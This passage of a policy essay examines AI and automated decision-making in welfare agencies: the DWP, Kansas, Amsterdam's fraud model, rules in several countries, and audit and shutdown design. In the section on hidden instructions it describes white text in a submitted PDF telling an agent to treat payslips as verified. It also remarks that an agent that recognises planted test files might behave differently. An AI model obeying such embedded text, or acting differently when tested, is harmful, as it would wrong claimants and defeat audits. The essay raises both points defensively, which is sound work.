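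The department has better measurements of an older model. Since May 2022 it has flagged suspicious requests for advances, which are loans to new claimants waiting for their first payment. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the department found the model about three times as effective as random selection. The share of flagged requests that are fraudulent depends on how common fraud is. If 5 percent of random requests were fraudulent, 15 percent of the flagged ones would be, and the other 85 percent would come from honest people who had to wait or find more evidence.

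The model also flagged people aged 45 or over and non-UK nationals too often. It saved an estimated £4.4 million, about a tenth of 1 percent of the £4.5 billion or so that all the department's counter-fraud work saved over roughly the same period, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Advances are a small part of the system, with 1.4 million of them worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25 (DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*), but the model's savings were small even compared with that amount.

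The department first published its detailed fairness results in July 2025. It has since released more about how the model operates, but with heavy redactions, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. Some secrecy about fraud detection is reasonable, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the new model singles out the same groups.

The DWP's plan for an AI assistant to help caseworkers make decisions is at a much earlier stage. In May 2026 it won a civil service competition and £50,000 of technical help (Horton, 2026, *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge*).

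### Settling routine claims in Kansas

Kansas replaced its labor department's 1970s system with one that settles some claims automatically and leaves staff the cases that need judgment. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that the old system was available only 65 percent of the time, and that training a new employee now takes two weeks instead of eight. These changes help claimants who couldn't get through before, but the figures don't measure how often the automatic decisions are wrong or how well the system recognises cases that need a person. The second matters more, because staff can't apply their judgment to cases the system doesn't send them.

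### How an agent differs from a decision tree

A current AI model could take seconds to read the faxed form that Michigan's MiDAS could not process. It could also tell an Indiana applicant, who had to guess, which one of 25 documents was missing, and show someone in Idaho which answer had lowered their budget.

An agent can make exceptions, too. Dedyaev observes that a frontline official could soften a rule for one person, whereas an agency can soften a coded rule only by redesigning the system. An agent falls between the two. If a Dutch parent wrote that a flood had destroyed her bank statements, an agent could look up the flood, ask the childminder for receipts and propose a smaller repayment, even if no programmer had planned for floods.

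But the agent would have to be allowed to consider a person's own earnings reports. An agent told to disregard Deanna Amato's, as the officers were, would probably have raised the same debt faster.

In the test for a single check, an agent mainly reduces C, the running cost. Take the invented agency that considered phoning everyone it had flagged. Once a simple software rule had removed most of the errors, the calls prevented only 800 more, worth $1.2 million, and cost too much. The table compares those calls with two things an agent could do, assuming about $1 a case:

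| Per year | Caseworker calls | Agent calls | Agent checks records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented (N × H) | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Running cost (C) | $2.4 million | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Delay (D) | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | $0.1 million |
| Deterrence (E) | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | None |
| Total cost | $3.8 million | $1.5 million | $0.2 million |

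A phone call from an agent still fails the test, because eligible people miss it and drop out. Checking records without contacting the claimant passes easily, and would pass even if it prevented only a quarter as many errors. So the checks that agents make worthwhile are mostly those that require nothing from the claimant. HMRC's payroll check is a good example, since an agent might well be able to make the judgments that managers didn't trust temporary staff to make.

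The DWP has similar work to do. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) estimates that in 2025–26 the department overpaid £62 million by failing to consider income from other benefits, although its own records show which benefits a claimant receives. The department treats some of these mistakes as the claimant's fault.

Some of the work also moves to other people. An agent could have written to employers about all 867,000 Robodebt discrepancies for very little money, but the employers would still have had to look up the pay records.

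Cheap checks will help claimants only if agencies use them for that purpose. Dedyaev argues that welfare systems tend to drift from support towards control because savings and detected violations are easy to count, while prevented harm is not. The DWP has promised £14.6 billion in gross savings from its work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31. But it also estimates that in 2025–26 claimants missed out on £3.7 billion through their own mistakes and another £1.2 billion through officials' mistakes. An agent that reads a whole file to look for an overpayment could also look for an underpayment at almost no extra cost.

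Agencies can also use models to choose whom to help. Los Angeles County uses one to find people at risk of homelessness. If it picks the wrong person, the county spends money on someone who would have avoided homelessness anyway, but nobody loses a benefit.

### One mistake in every file

People make different mistakes from each other, and copies of the same model often make the same one. Suppose 20 referees each decide 500 appeals and each has a one in 20 chance of misreading a certain rule. On average 500 of the 10,000 rulings will be wrong. If one model drafts all 10,000 and has the same one in 20 chance, the average is still 500, but it comes from a 95 percent chance of no such errors and a 5 percent chance that every ruling is wrong. (This leaves out the referees who check the drafts.)

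When referees disagree, two people with the same facts get different rulings, and a lawyer may notice. A mistake that appears in every ruling is harder to notice because it looks like the law. But an agency that finds the mistake can correct it in every case at once.

An error in an AI agent may be harder to find than one in older software. Michigan's auditors could read the decision trees and see that a claimant who ticked "needed the money" would be found to have committed fraud. Auditors can't read an AI model's reasoning from its code, so they have to test the model on many cases.

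### Wrong facts and hidden instructions

AI models sometimes produce false statements, such as a reference to a law that doesn't apply or a date that isn't in the file. In Nevada's tests, the tool at times cited the wrong state law and failed to use all the documents in an appeal. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, says both problems have been fixed, though he said teaching the tool to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought".

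A referee can look up any law a draft ruling cites, but may not notice that a document was left out, because the ruling can still read well without it. The decision letter should therefore list the documents the tool used, so that the claimant can see whether any are missing.

People can also hide instructions to an agent in the documents they submit. An AI model takes in both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and it can confuse the two. Somebody could add a line of white text to a PDF telling the agent to treat the attached payslips as verified. A person wouldn't see the line, but the agent might follow it. Employers also submit evidence in unemployment appeals, so the trick could make an honest claimant lose their benefit as well as help a dishonest one. This concern is based on how the models work, not on a known attack on a benefit agency. An agency can limit the damage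 by not letting the agent that reads documents change payments.

### Reasons and objections

Indiana's refusal letters gave almost no reasons. An agent can write every claimant a clear, personal letter, but the reasons in it may not be the ones that produced the decision. A claimant who believes a false reason will collect evidence on the wrong point and lose the appeal.

Officials give false reasons too, but an auditor can run the same case through an agent twice. If changing only the claimant's nationality changes the result, nationality affected the decision, whatever reason the letter gives.

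Replacing caseworkers with agents also removes people who might object. Michigan's automated fraud findings stopped after staff complained to the director. An agent could make the same mistake thousands of times without warning anybody, unless the agency has told it to report doubts and somebody reads the reports.

An agency could have a second model check the first. That would catch some mistakes, but two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same ones, and neither is likely to contact a journalist, as a Centrelink employee did.

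### Does a person have to decide?

At a conference in October, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said it was "untenable" for the government to keep a person involved in every AI task because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would give agents "minimal privileges" and monitor them continuously. His department also oversees food aid, but he was talking about IT, not about who gets benefits. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the US customs agency, argued for keeping people involved, on the grounds that whoever hands over the power remains responsible for the consequences.

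Staff shortages are one argument against human review. Ben Green, who surveyed 41 oversight policies, made a more basic one: reviewers may lend their authority to a system they can't really correct.

System-wide scrutiny might do better. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that American law has tried to control expert agencies by adding more and more procedures, which have made government slower and harder to understand. For example, changing one number in an air-quality standard took three years and involved processing 700,000 comments. He proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests and versions, and go through a new public process when an update in effect changes a rule. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI properly.

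His economic argument is good. An agency can reuse one evaluation across many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the caseload. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", and nobody could follow all of those case by case. Scrutiny of the whole system would also have been the right kind of oversight for several of the worst failures. In Idaho, for example, better reviewers could not have repaired the poor data behind the budget formula.

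But a system can pass an audit and still be wrong about a particular person. If an agency made one decision about each of 23 million people, an error rate of only 1 percent would still mean wrong decisions about 230,000 people, each of whom would need somebody to look at their own evidence.

People who want a human to decide usually want more than accuracy. An opinion piece in The Nevada Independent complained that the state had decided a claimant's crisis "doesn't warrant a human being's full attention". Frank Pasquale argues for a human decision-maker on similar grounds. State senator Dina Neal objects that Nevadans can't refuse to have the tool handle their appeals.

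Beyond accuracy, Abiri (2026) asks in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* whether people accept power as rightful, and argues that this depends on rules they recognise, reasons they can follow and an impartial review. A person doesn't have to make every decision. Where an agency can't explain each output in full, Abiri would accept published principles, short letters in plain language and a predictable way to get a decision reconsidered, with remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual case.

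Acceptance is not enough by itself, since people can accept a system that is often wrong. Abiri doesn't offer it as a substitute for accuracy. But the argument helps show which decisions most need a human. Few claimants would object if software renewed their benefit without consulting anyone. The demand for a human is much stronger when the agency wants to take money away, especially if the case depends on whether somebody is telling the truth.

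Reserving human review for those cases also weakens the claim that it is unaffordable. Suppose an agency flags 100,000 people a year, and an agent clears 80,000 of them from existing records. If an officer spends 45 minutes on each of the other 20,000, that takes 15,000 hours, or eight or nine full-time staff. At $60 an hour, it costs $900,000, well under half the cost of having caseworkers phone everyone. These numbers are invented, but the cost would become prohibitive only if the agent cleared far fewer people.

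Some claimants might still prefer the agent. A person with rent due may want an answer today more than a hearing next month, and an agency could offer both. The choice would be fair only if the benefit continued during the wait, because otherwise the people with the least money would have to take the agent's answer.

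## Rules and tests that keep the checks in place

An agency can drop claimants' hearings with a person in its next budget unless a law requires them. Several governments now have rules about automated decisions. Many of the ideas in those rules appeared in *Technological Due Process* (2008), an article by the American legal scholar Danielle Citron.

Citron was writing about ordinary software. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. A programmer who turns a statute into code has to decide what its vague words mean. In effect the programmer makes policy, although nobody has given them that authority and the public has had no chance to comment. The software then applies the policy to everyone, and the officer who hears an appeal may not be able to see it. Abiri describes Citron's answer as a form of due process designed for decisions and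 rules made in code. Among other things, she wanted agencies to:

- record which facts and rules the software used in each case, so that the notice can state them
- make hearing officers explain how far they relied on the computer
- publish the code, and test it on sample cases before launch and after every change
- leave decisions that need judgment to people.

She also criticised the way courts weigh costs under *Mathews*. A court that counts only the person in front of it will undervalue any check that corrects a program. Suppose, using invented figures, that an expert would charge $20,000 to examine a program that has wrongly cut one woman's benefit by $1,500. The examination looks wasteful for her case alone, but if the same fault affects 2,000 people, finding it prevents $3 million of harm.

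### Who has to follow which rules

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) explains that the restriction also covers decisions a person rubber-stamps. A government can still authorise automated benefit decisions by law if the law contains suitable safeguards.

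The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article broadly in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court's reasoning could also apply to a benefit agency whose officers nearly always follow a model's score, though it is unclear whether being picked for an investigation is a serious enough effect for the article to apply.

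The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for AI that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, or to cut or reclaim them. It classes these systems as high-risk, so agencies will have to keep logs, assess the effect on people's rights and give trained staff the authority to oversee the systems. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. If a system is already in use by then, a public authority has until August 2, 2030 to make it comply, unless its design changes significantly before that. An agency that launches a model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for nearly three years before the duties apply.

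Britain has moved the other way. The UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22 in February 2026. It generally lets a computer make significant decisions alone, but gives the person affected the right to be told about the decision, present their case, have a human intervene and contest the result. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, calls this a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter limits remain for health records and other sensitive data, so an agency would need specific legal grounds to automate decisions on disability benefits. Regulations that took effect on May 12 also require the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions,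 according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

The main document for American federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB). It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration, and Friedler (2026) traces both to earlier work on the harm that AI can do to civil rights. The 2025 memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to important services. It applies whether or not a person oversees the decision, which makes it broader than the British act in this respect. Agencies must stop using such a system unless they test it, assess and monitor its impact, and train the staff who use it. But an agency's chief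 AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations.

M-25-21 does not bind state governments, so it would not have covered the state systems that failed in Michigan, Indiana, Idaho, Arkansas and Missouri. It also does not cover Nevada's appeals tool.

A 1988 amendment to the US Privacy Act contains the safeguard that Robodebt and the Child Benefit rollout most obviously lacked. Under the amendment, an agency generally may not cut a federal benefit because of a computer match until it has independently verified the information and given the person a chance to contest it. The rule also binds states when the match uses federal records, but it would not have covered Michigan's use of its own wage data.

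Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers systems that help officials decide as well as those that decide alone. Before launch, a department fills in a questionnaire that rates the system's impact from level 1 to 4, and higher levels have stricter requirements. The directive doesn't bind the provinces, which run most social assistance.

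Despite Robodebt, Australia still has no general law on automated decision-making. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework and a body to audit automated decisions, and the government agreed to consider a framework (iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on the framework (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). In September an independent member of Parliament, Kate Chaney, introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review (The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, 2026). The government was unlikely to support it because it was still consulting on its own version,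 according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

Australian ministers still propose automation one programme at a time. In June, former Human Rights Commissioner Edward Santow and his co-author Sacher (2026) criticised a bill that would allow automated decisions about disability support with few safeguards, and wanted it to spell out which decisions are safe to automate. Australia does have one useful rule, which is that a computer can make a decision under an act only if legislation expressly allows it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) sets out this rule for officials who commission new laws. Senate committees then look at whether a bill that would allow this lets a system make decisions that call for discretion, or apply fixed criteria where each case needs individual judgment.

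The table lists the rule now in force that comes closest to requiring each check.

| Check | Closest rule | Who must follow it | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before action | Show that the AI's data suit its purpose | US federal agencies | Does not require proof in each case |
| Second source | Verify a computer match before cutting a benefit | US agencies, for federal benefits | Matches that use only a state's own records |
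| Human review | No serious decision by computer alone | Organisations in the EU | A law can authorise it, with safeguards |
| Human review | A person makes the final decision | Canadian federal departments | Systems rated level 1 or 2 |
| Notice and reasons | Give people information about the decision | UK organisations | Decisions with meaningful human involvement |
| Appeal | Timely human review and a chance to appeal | US federal agencies | Only "when appropriate" |
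| Discretion | Get express legal authority before a computer decides | Australian federal agencies | Parliament can authorise almost anything |
| Volume limits | None | | |
| Outside audit | Independent review of the impact assessment | US federal agencies | The reviewer works for the same agency |

Ordinary benefit law fills some of the gaps. An Australian court has ruled that the government can't base a debt on averaged tax data alone, and under American Medicaid rules, payment continues during an appeal if the person files it promptly. But none of the AI rules in the table requires an agency to keep paying while someone appeals, and none limits how many people an agency can accuse in a week. Those two checks would have greatly reduced the harm in several of the failures.

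### Review that exists only on paper

Rules about AI often leave out simple software. M-25-21 excludes systems whose behaviour "is defined only by human-defined rules", and the preamble to the EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion. In Britain, the ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) suggests that a system may not be making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person has set. Its example is a shop's software that rejects certain payment cards.

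MiDAS and Robodebt both applied fixed rules, so M-25-21 would have covered neither, even if a federal agency had run them. An AI agent that did the same job would count as AI, so an agency could avoid the memo's extra duties by choosing fixed-rule software. The GDPR is better designed because Article 22 applies whatever kind of program makes the decision.

A bigger gap is that the British safeguards, like Article 22, cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If the new act had been in force in 2025, HMRC could have argued that they did not apply to its Child Benefit suspensions, because staff had made each one by hand.

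The ICO draft would make that argument harder. The reviewer would have to consider the relevant data, understand how the system works and have the authority to change the outcome. The review would have to happen in every case, before the decision takes effect, so occasional spot checks wouldn't count. These are mostly the conditions that Michigan's examiners and the compliance officers in Deanna Amato's case lacked, although the list doesn't include enough time to do the review. But it is only a draft, and the act lets a minister define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

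A rule of this kind also gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer in name only. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026) reports that the ICO found many employers reviewing job applications superficially or inconsistently while claiming that human review put them outside the restrictions. The applicants did not know that a computer was making the decision. There is no equivalent survey of benefit agencies, but they have the same incentive and usually larger backlogs.

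The American approach has its own weakness, because agencies classify their own systems. They had until April 3, 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reports that several met the deadline, including the Labor Department, while others were still working and a few appeared to have missed it. Some had exempted systems by relabelling them as not high-impact. According to FedScoop, the Energy Department did this with two systems at a national laboratory, one of them Microsoft's Copilot office assistant. That may well have been correct, since an office assistant doesn't usually decide anyone's rights. But an agency could relabel a benefits model the same way. It would have to publish a summary of some of these decisions, but nobody outside the agency has to approve them first.

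The simplest repair would be to give everyone who loses a benefit the right to reasons, time to reply and a real appeal, whether a computer, an official or both made the decision. An agency would then gain nothing by arguing about who or what made it.

### Amsterdam tests its fraud model on real applicants

Rules about testing are only useful if the tests can find a problem and somebody acts on the result. Amsterdam met both conditions with a model that screened welfare applications. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw examined the model's code and results together. Few agencies have been as careful. Rotterdam told the reporters it had never run code to test whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

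Amsterdam's staff already screened applications for mistakes and sent doubtful ones to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city wanted a model that would send fewer people to investigators while finding more applications that deserved rejection. It also wanted the model to be fair to vulnerable groups. The model, called Smart Check, worked like this:

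1. It took 15 pieces of information about each applicant. None of them was gender, ethnic background or another characteristic protected by discrimination law.
2. It combined them into a risk score. The city chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each piece of information raised or lowered the score.
3. It sent every application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator, who decided what to do.

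The city trained the model on past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas staff flagged only about 7 percent of people in their ordinary work. The city admitted that the label was partly subjective. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of foreigners, the model could reproduce that bias.

Leaving out protected characteristics doesn't guarantee fairness, because other details can stand in for them. The city therefore compared the model's mistakes across groups, and had to decide which comparison mattered. The table converts Lighthouse's percentages for the original model into numbers of people. Its first row is calculated from the others.

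| Per 1,000 people in each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, according to staff | 470 | 597 |
| Flagged by the model | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 40% | 33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 26% | 44% |

By the measure in the fourth row, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, because a larger share of those it flagged had done nothing to justify it. By the measure in the last row, it treated foreigners much worse, because among applicants who had done nothing to justify a flag, foreigners were far more likely to be flagged. The measures can disagree because staff had judged a larger share of the foreigners' applications worth investigating. As long as that share differs between groups, making the model fairer by one measure will generally make it less fair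 by another.

The city chose the measure in the third row because investigations hurt people, and it wanted needless ones to affect the same share of each group. This seems sensible for a welfare office, though all of these measures depend on whether staff were right about who deserved investigating.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Staff screening had different biases. Staff were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to wrongly investigate foreigners than Dutch people.

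To correct the model, the city changed how much each training example counted. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to Westerners and less to non-Westerners, and it did the reverse among the rest. This weakened the link between foreign nationality and suspicion, and most of the gap between the two groups disappeared. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

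From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real investigations. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreigners, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than staff at finding applications that warranted one. The city shelved the model in late November.

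The model probably caused too many investigations because it had learned from examples in which half the people were suspect, while few actual applicants were. The city could have fixed this by raising the 0.56 threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though with only three months of applications, chance may account for some of it. The pilot was also less informative because the model completely replaced screening by staff. If staff had screened a random half of the applications, the city could have compared their decisions with the model's on similar groups of people.

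The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran Lighthouse's tests itself and sent back totals. It could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, but the reporters saw no sign that it had adjusted the numbers.

The researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened, and that it might be better to prevent fraud instead. Amsterdam's experience partly supports her first point. The offline test caught one bias before it hurt anyone, but the other appeared only with real applicants. The pilot was still worth running, because it lasted three months and the city had promised in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register to judge afterwards whether the new method was better for residents. Without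 the pilot, the city might have used the corrected model for years because it had tested well.

M-25-21 exempts small pilots from its minimum practices, except where those practices are practicable. This makes pilots easier to run, but an agency that used the exemption to skip measuring errors would lose the main benefit of a pilot. The European Union's July 2026 amendments let agencies use sensitive data such as ethnicity to check for bias, under strict conditions, but do not require an agency to check for bias in a model it buys.

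### How to audit an agent

Amsterdam's model only chose whom to investigate. An agent that ends benefits or raises debts against claimants can do more damage. An agency needs to keep checking it after the pilot, because the supplier may update the model, and the law and the claimants will change.

The basic method is to have people decide a random sample of cases afresh. Each week, officers would receive some of the files in which the agent had decided against the claimant, including those of people who never replied. They would not see the agent's conclusion, and they would have to get evidence that the agent didn't have, such as payslips from the employer. Otherwise they would often confirm only that the agent had read a misleading record correctly, which is roughly what happened when the Ombudsman examined Robodebt. Two officers should decide some of the files independently. If they disagree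 in 5 percent of cases, a 5 percent error rate for the agent may only show that the rules are unclear.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 adverse decisions a week. The agency accepts that 2 percent will be wrong but wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 6 percent. Officers recheck 300 decisions a week, and the agency suspends the agent if 12 or more of those are wrong.

| True error rate | Mistakes expected in 300 files | Chance of suspension that week |
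|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 2% |
| 4% | 12 | 54% |
| 6% | 18 | 95% |

The agency would suspend a satisfactory agent by chance about once a year. It would almost always catch a 6 percent error rate within a week, and it would miss a 4 percent rate four weeks in a row less than one time in 20. With a much smaller sample of 50 files a week and a similar rate of false alarms, it would catch a 6 percent error rate in only about a third of weeks.

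If each file takes 45 minutes, auditing 300 files a week takes 225 hours, or six full-time officers. At $60 an hour, that costs about $700,000 a year, or $1.35 for each adverse decision. If the share of adverse decisions that are wrong rose from 2 to 6 percent, 400 more people would be wronged each week. At $1,500 of harm per wrongful decision, the figure used in the earlier invented example, that adds $600,000 of harm a week. The audit would therefore cover its annual cost by revealing such a rise little more than a week sooner.

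The cost is a more serious objection for small agencies, because the sample has to be about as large for 10,000 decisions as for a million. An agency that makes 400 adverse decisions a week would have to recheck most of them, so it might as well have officers decide them all.

A random sample can also miss mistakes in unusual cases. If a rule affects one decision in 1,000, a sample of 300 has only about a one in four chance of including such a case. The agency can test for these mistakes with planted cases, which are files about invented people for which experts have agreed on the right answer in advance. One file might describe a casual worker whose yearly average hides months without pay, and another might contain a payslip with hidden instructions to the agent.

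Planted files should arrive through the normal channels and look like real ones, since an agent that could recognise a test might handle it differently. The agency would have to block any payments or letters that resulted. It should also replace the files regularly and avoid sharing them with the supplier. OMB similarly advises agencies that buy AI to make sure suppliers don't rely directly on the test data. The agency can run all the planted files again before each update to the model.

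The same method can show whether officers actually review the recommendations they receive. Over a month, a manager could put 50 wrong recommendations into the officers' queue and intercept them before they took effect. If the officers approve 40 of them, the agency does not have human review in practice, even if its policy requires it. Staff may reasonably resent the test, so the agency should not use the results to discipline them, but to find out what they need, such as more time or access to payroll records. The test would also provide the evidence Ben Green wants before agencies rely on human oversight.

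### Turning the agent off

M-25-21 requires agencies to have a plan for stopping high-impact AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level". It doesn't define that level, and none of the other rules sets an error rate at which a benefit agency has to stop. Without a set rate, managers have to decide whether to stop while the savings look good and the errors are still in dispute. Robodebt's managers were in that position and kept the scheme running for years.

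It is better to set the number before launch and make the suspension automatic. The agent would stop making adverse decisions but could keep renewing benefits and approving claims, so that the interruption would not hurt honest claimants. Someone outside the programme should decide when the agent can resume adverse decisions. Officers would recheck those made since the last satisfactory sample, starting with the cases of people who had already lost money.

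Successful appeals can serve as a second trigger. They arrive later than audit results, but they are decided by a body the agency doesn't control. So many of Michigan's fraud findings failed on appeal that any reasonable limit on reversals would have stopped MiDAS long before the agency's director did.

During a suspension, the agency keeps paying some people who no longer qualify, and cases pile up. Suspension requires a fallback, which Arkansas lacked when a judge stopped its care algorithm. An agency that wants to be able to switch an agent off has to keep a lawful manual procedure and enough officers who know how to use it.
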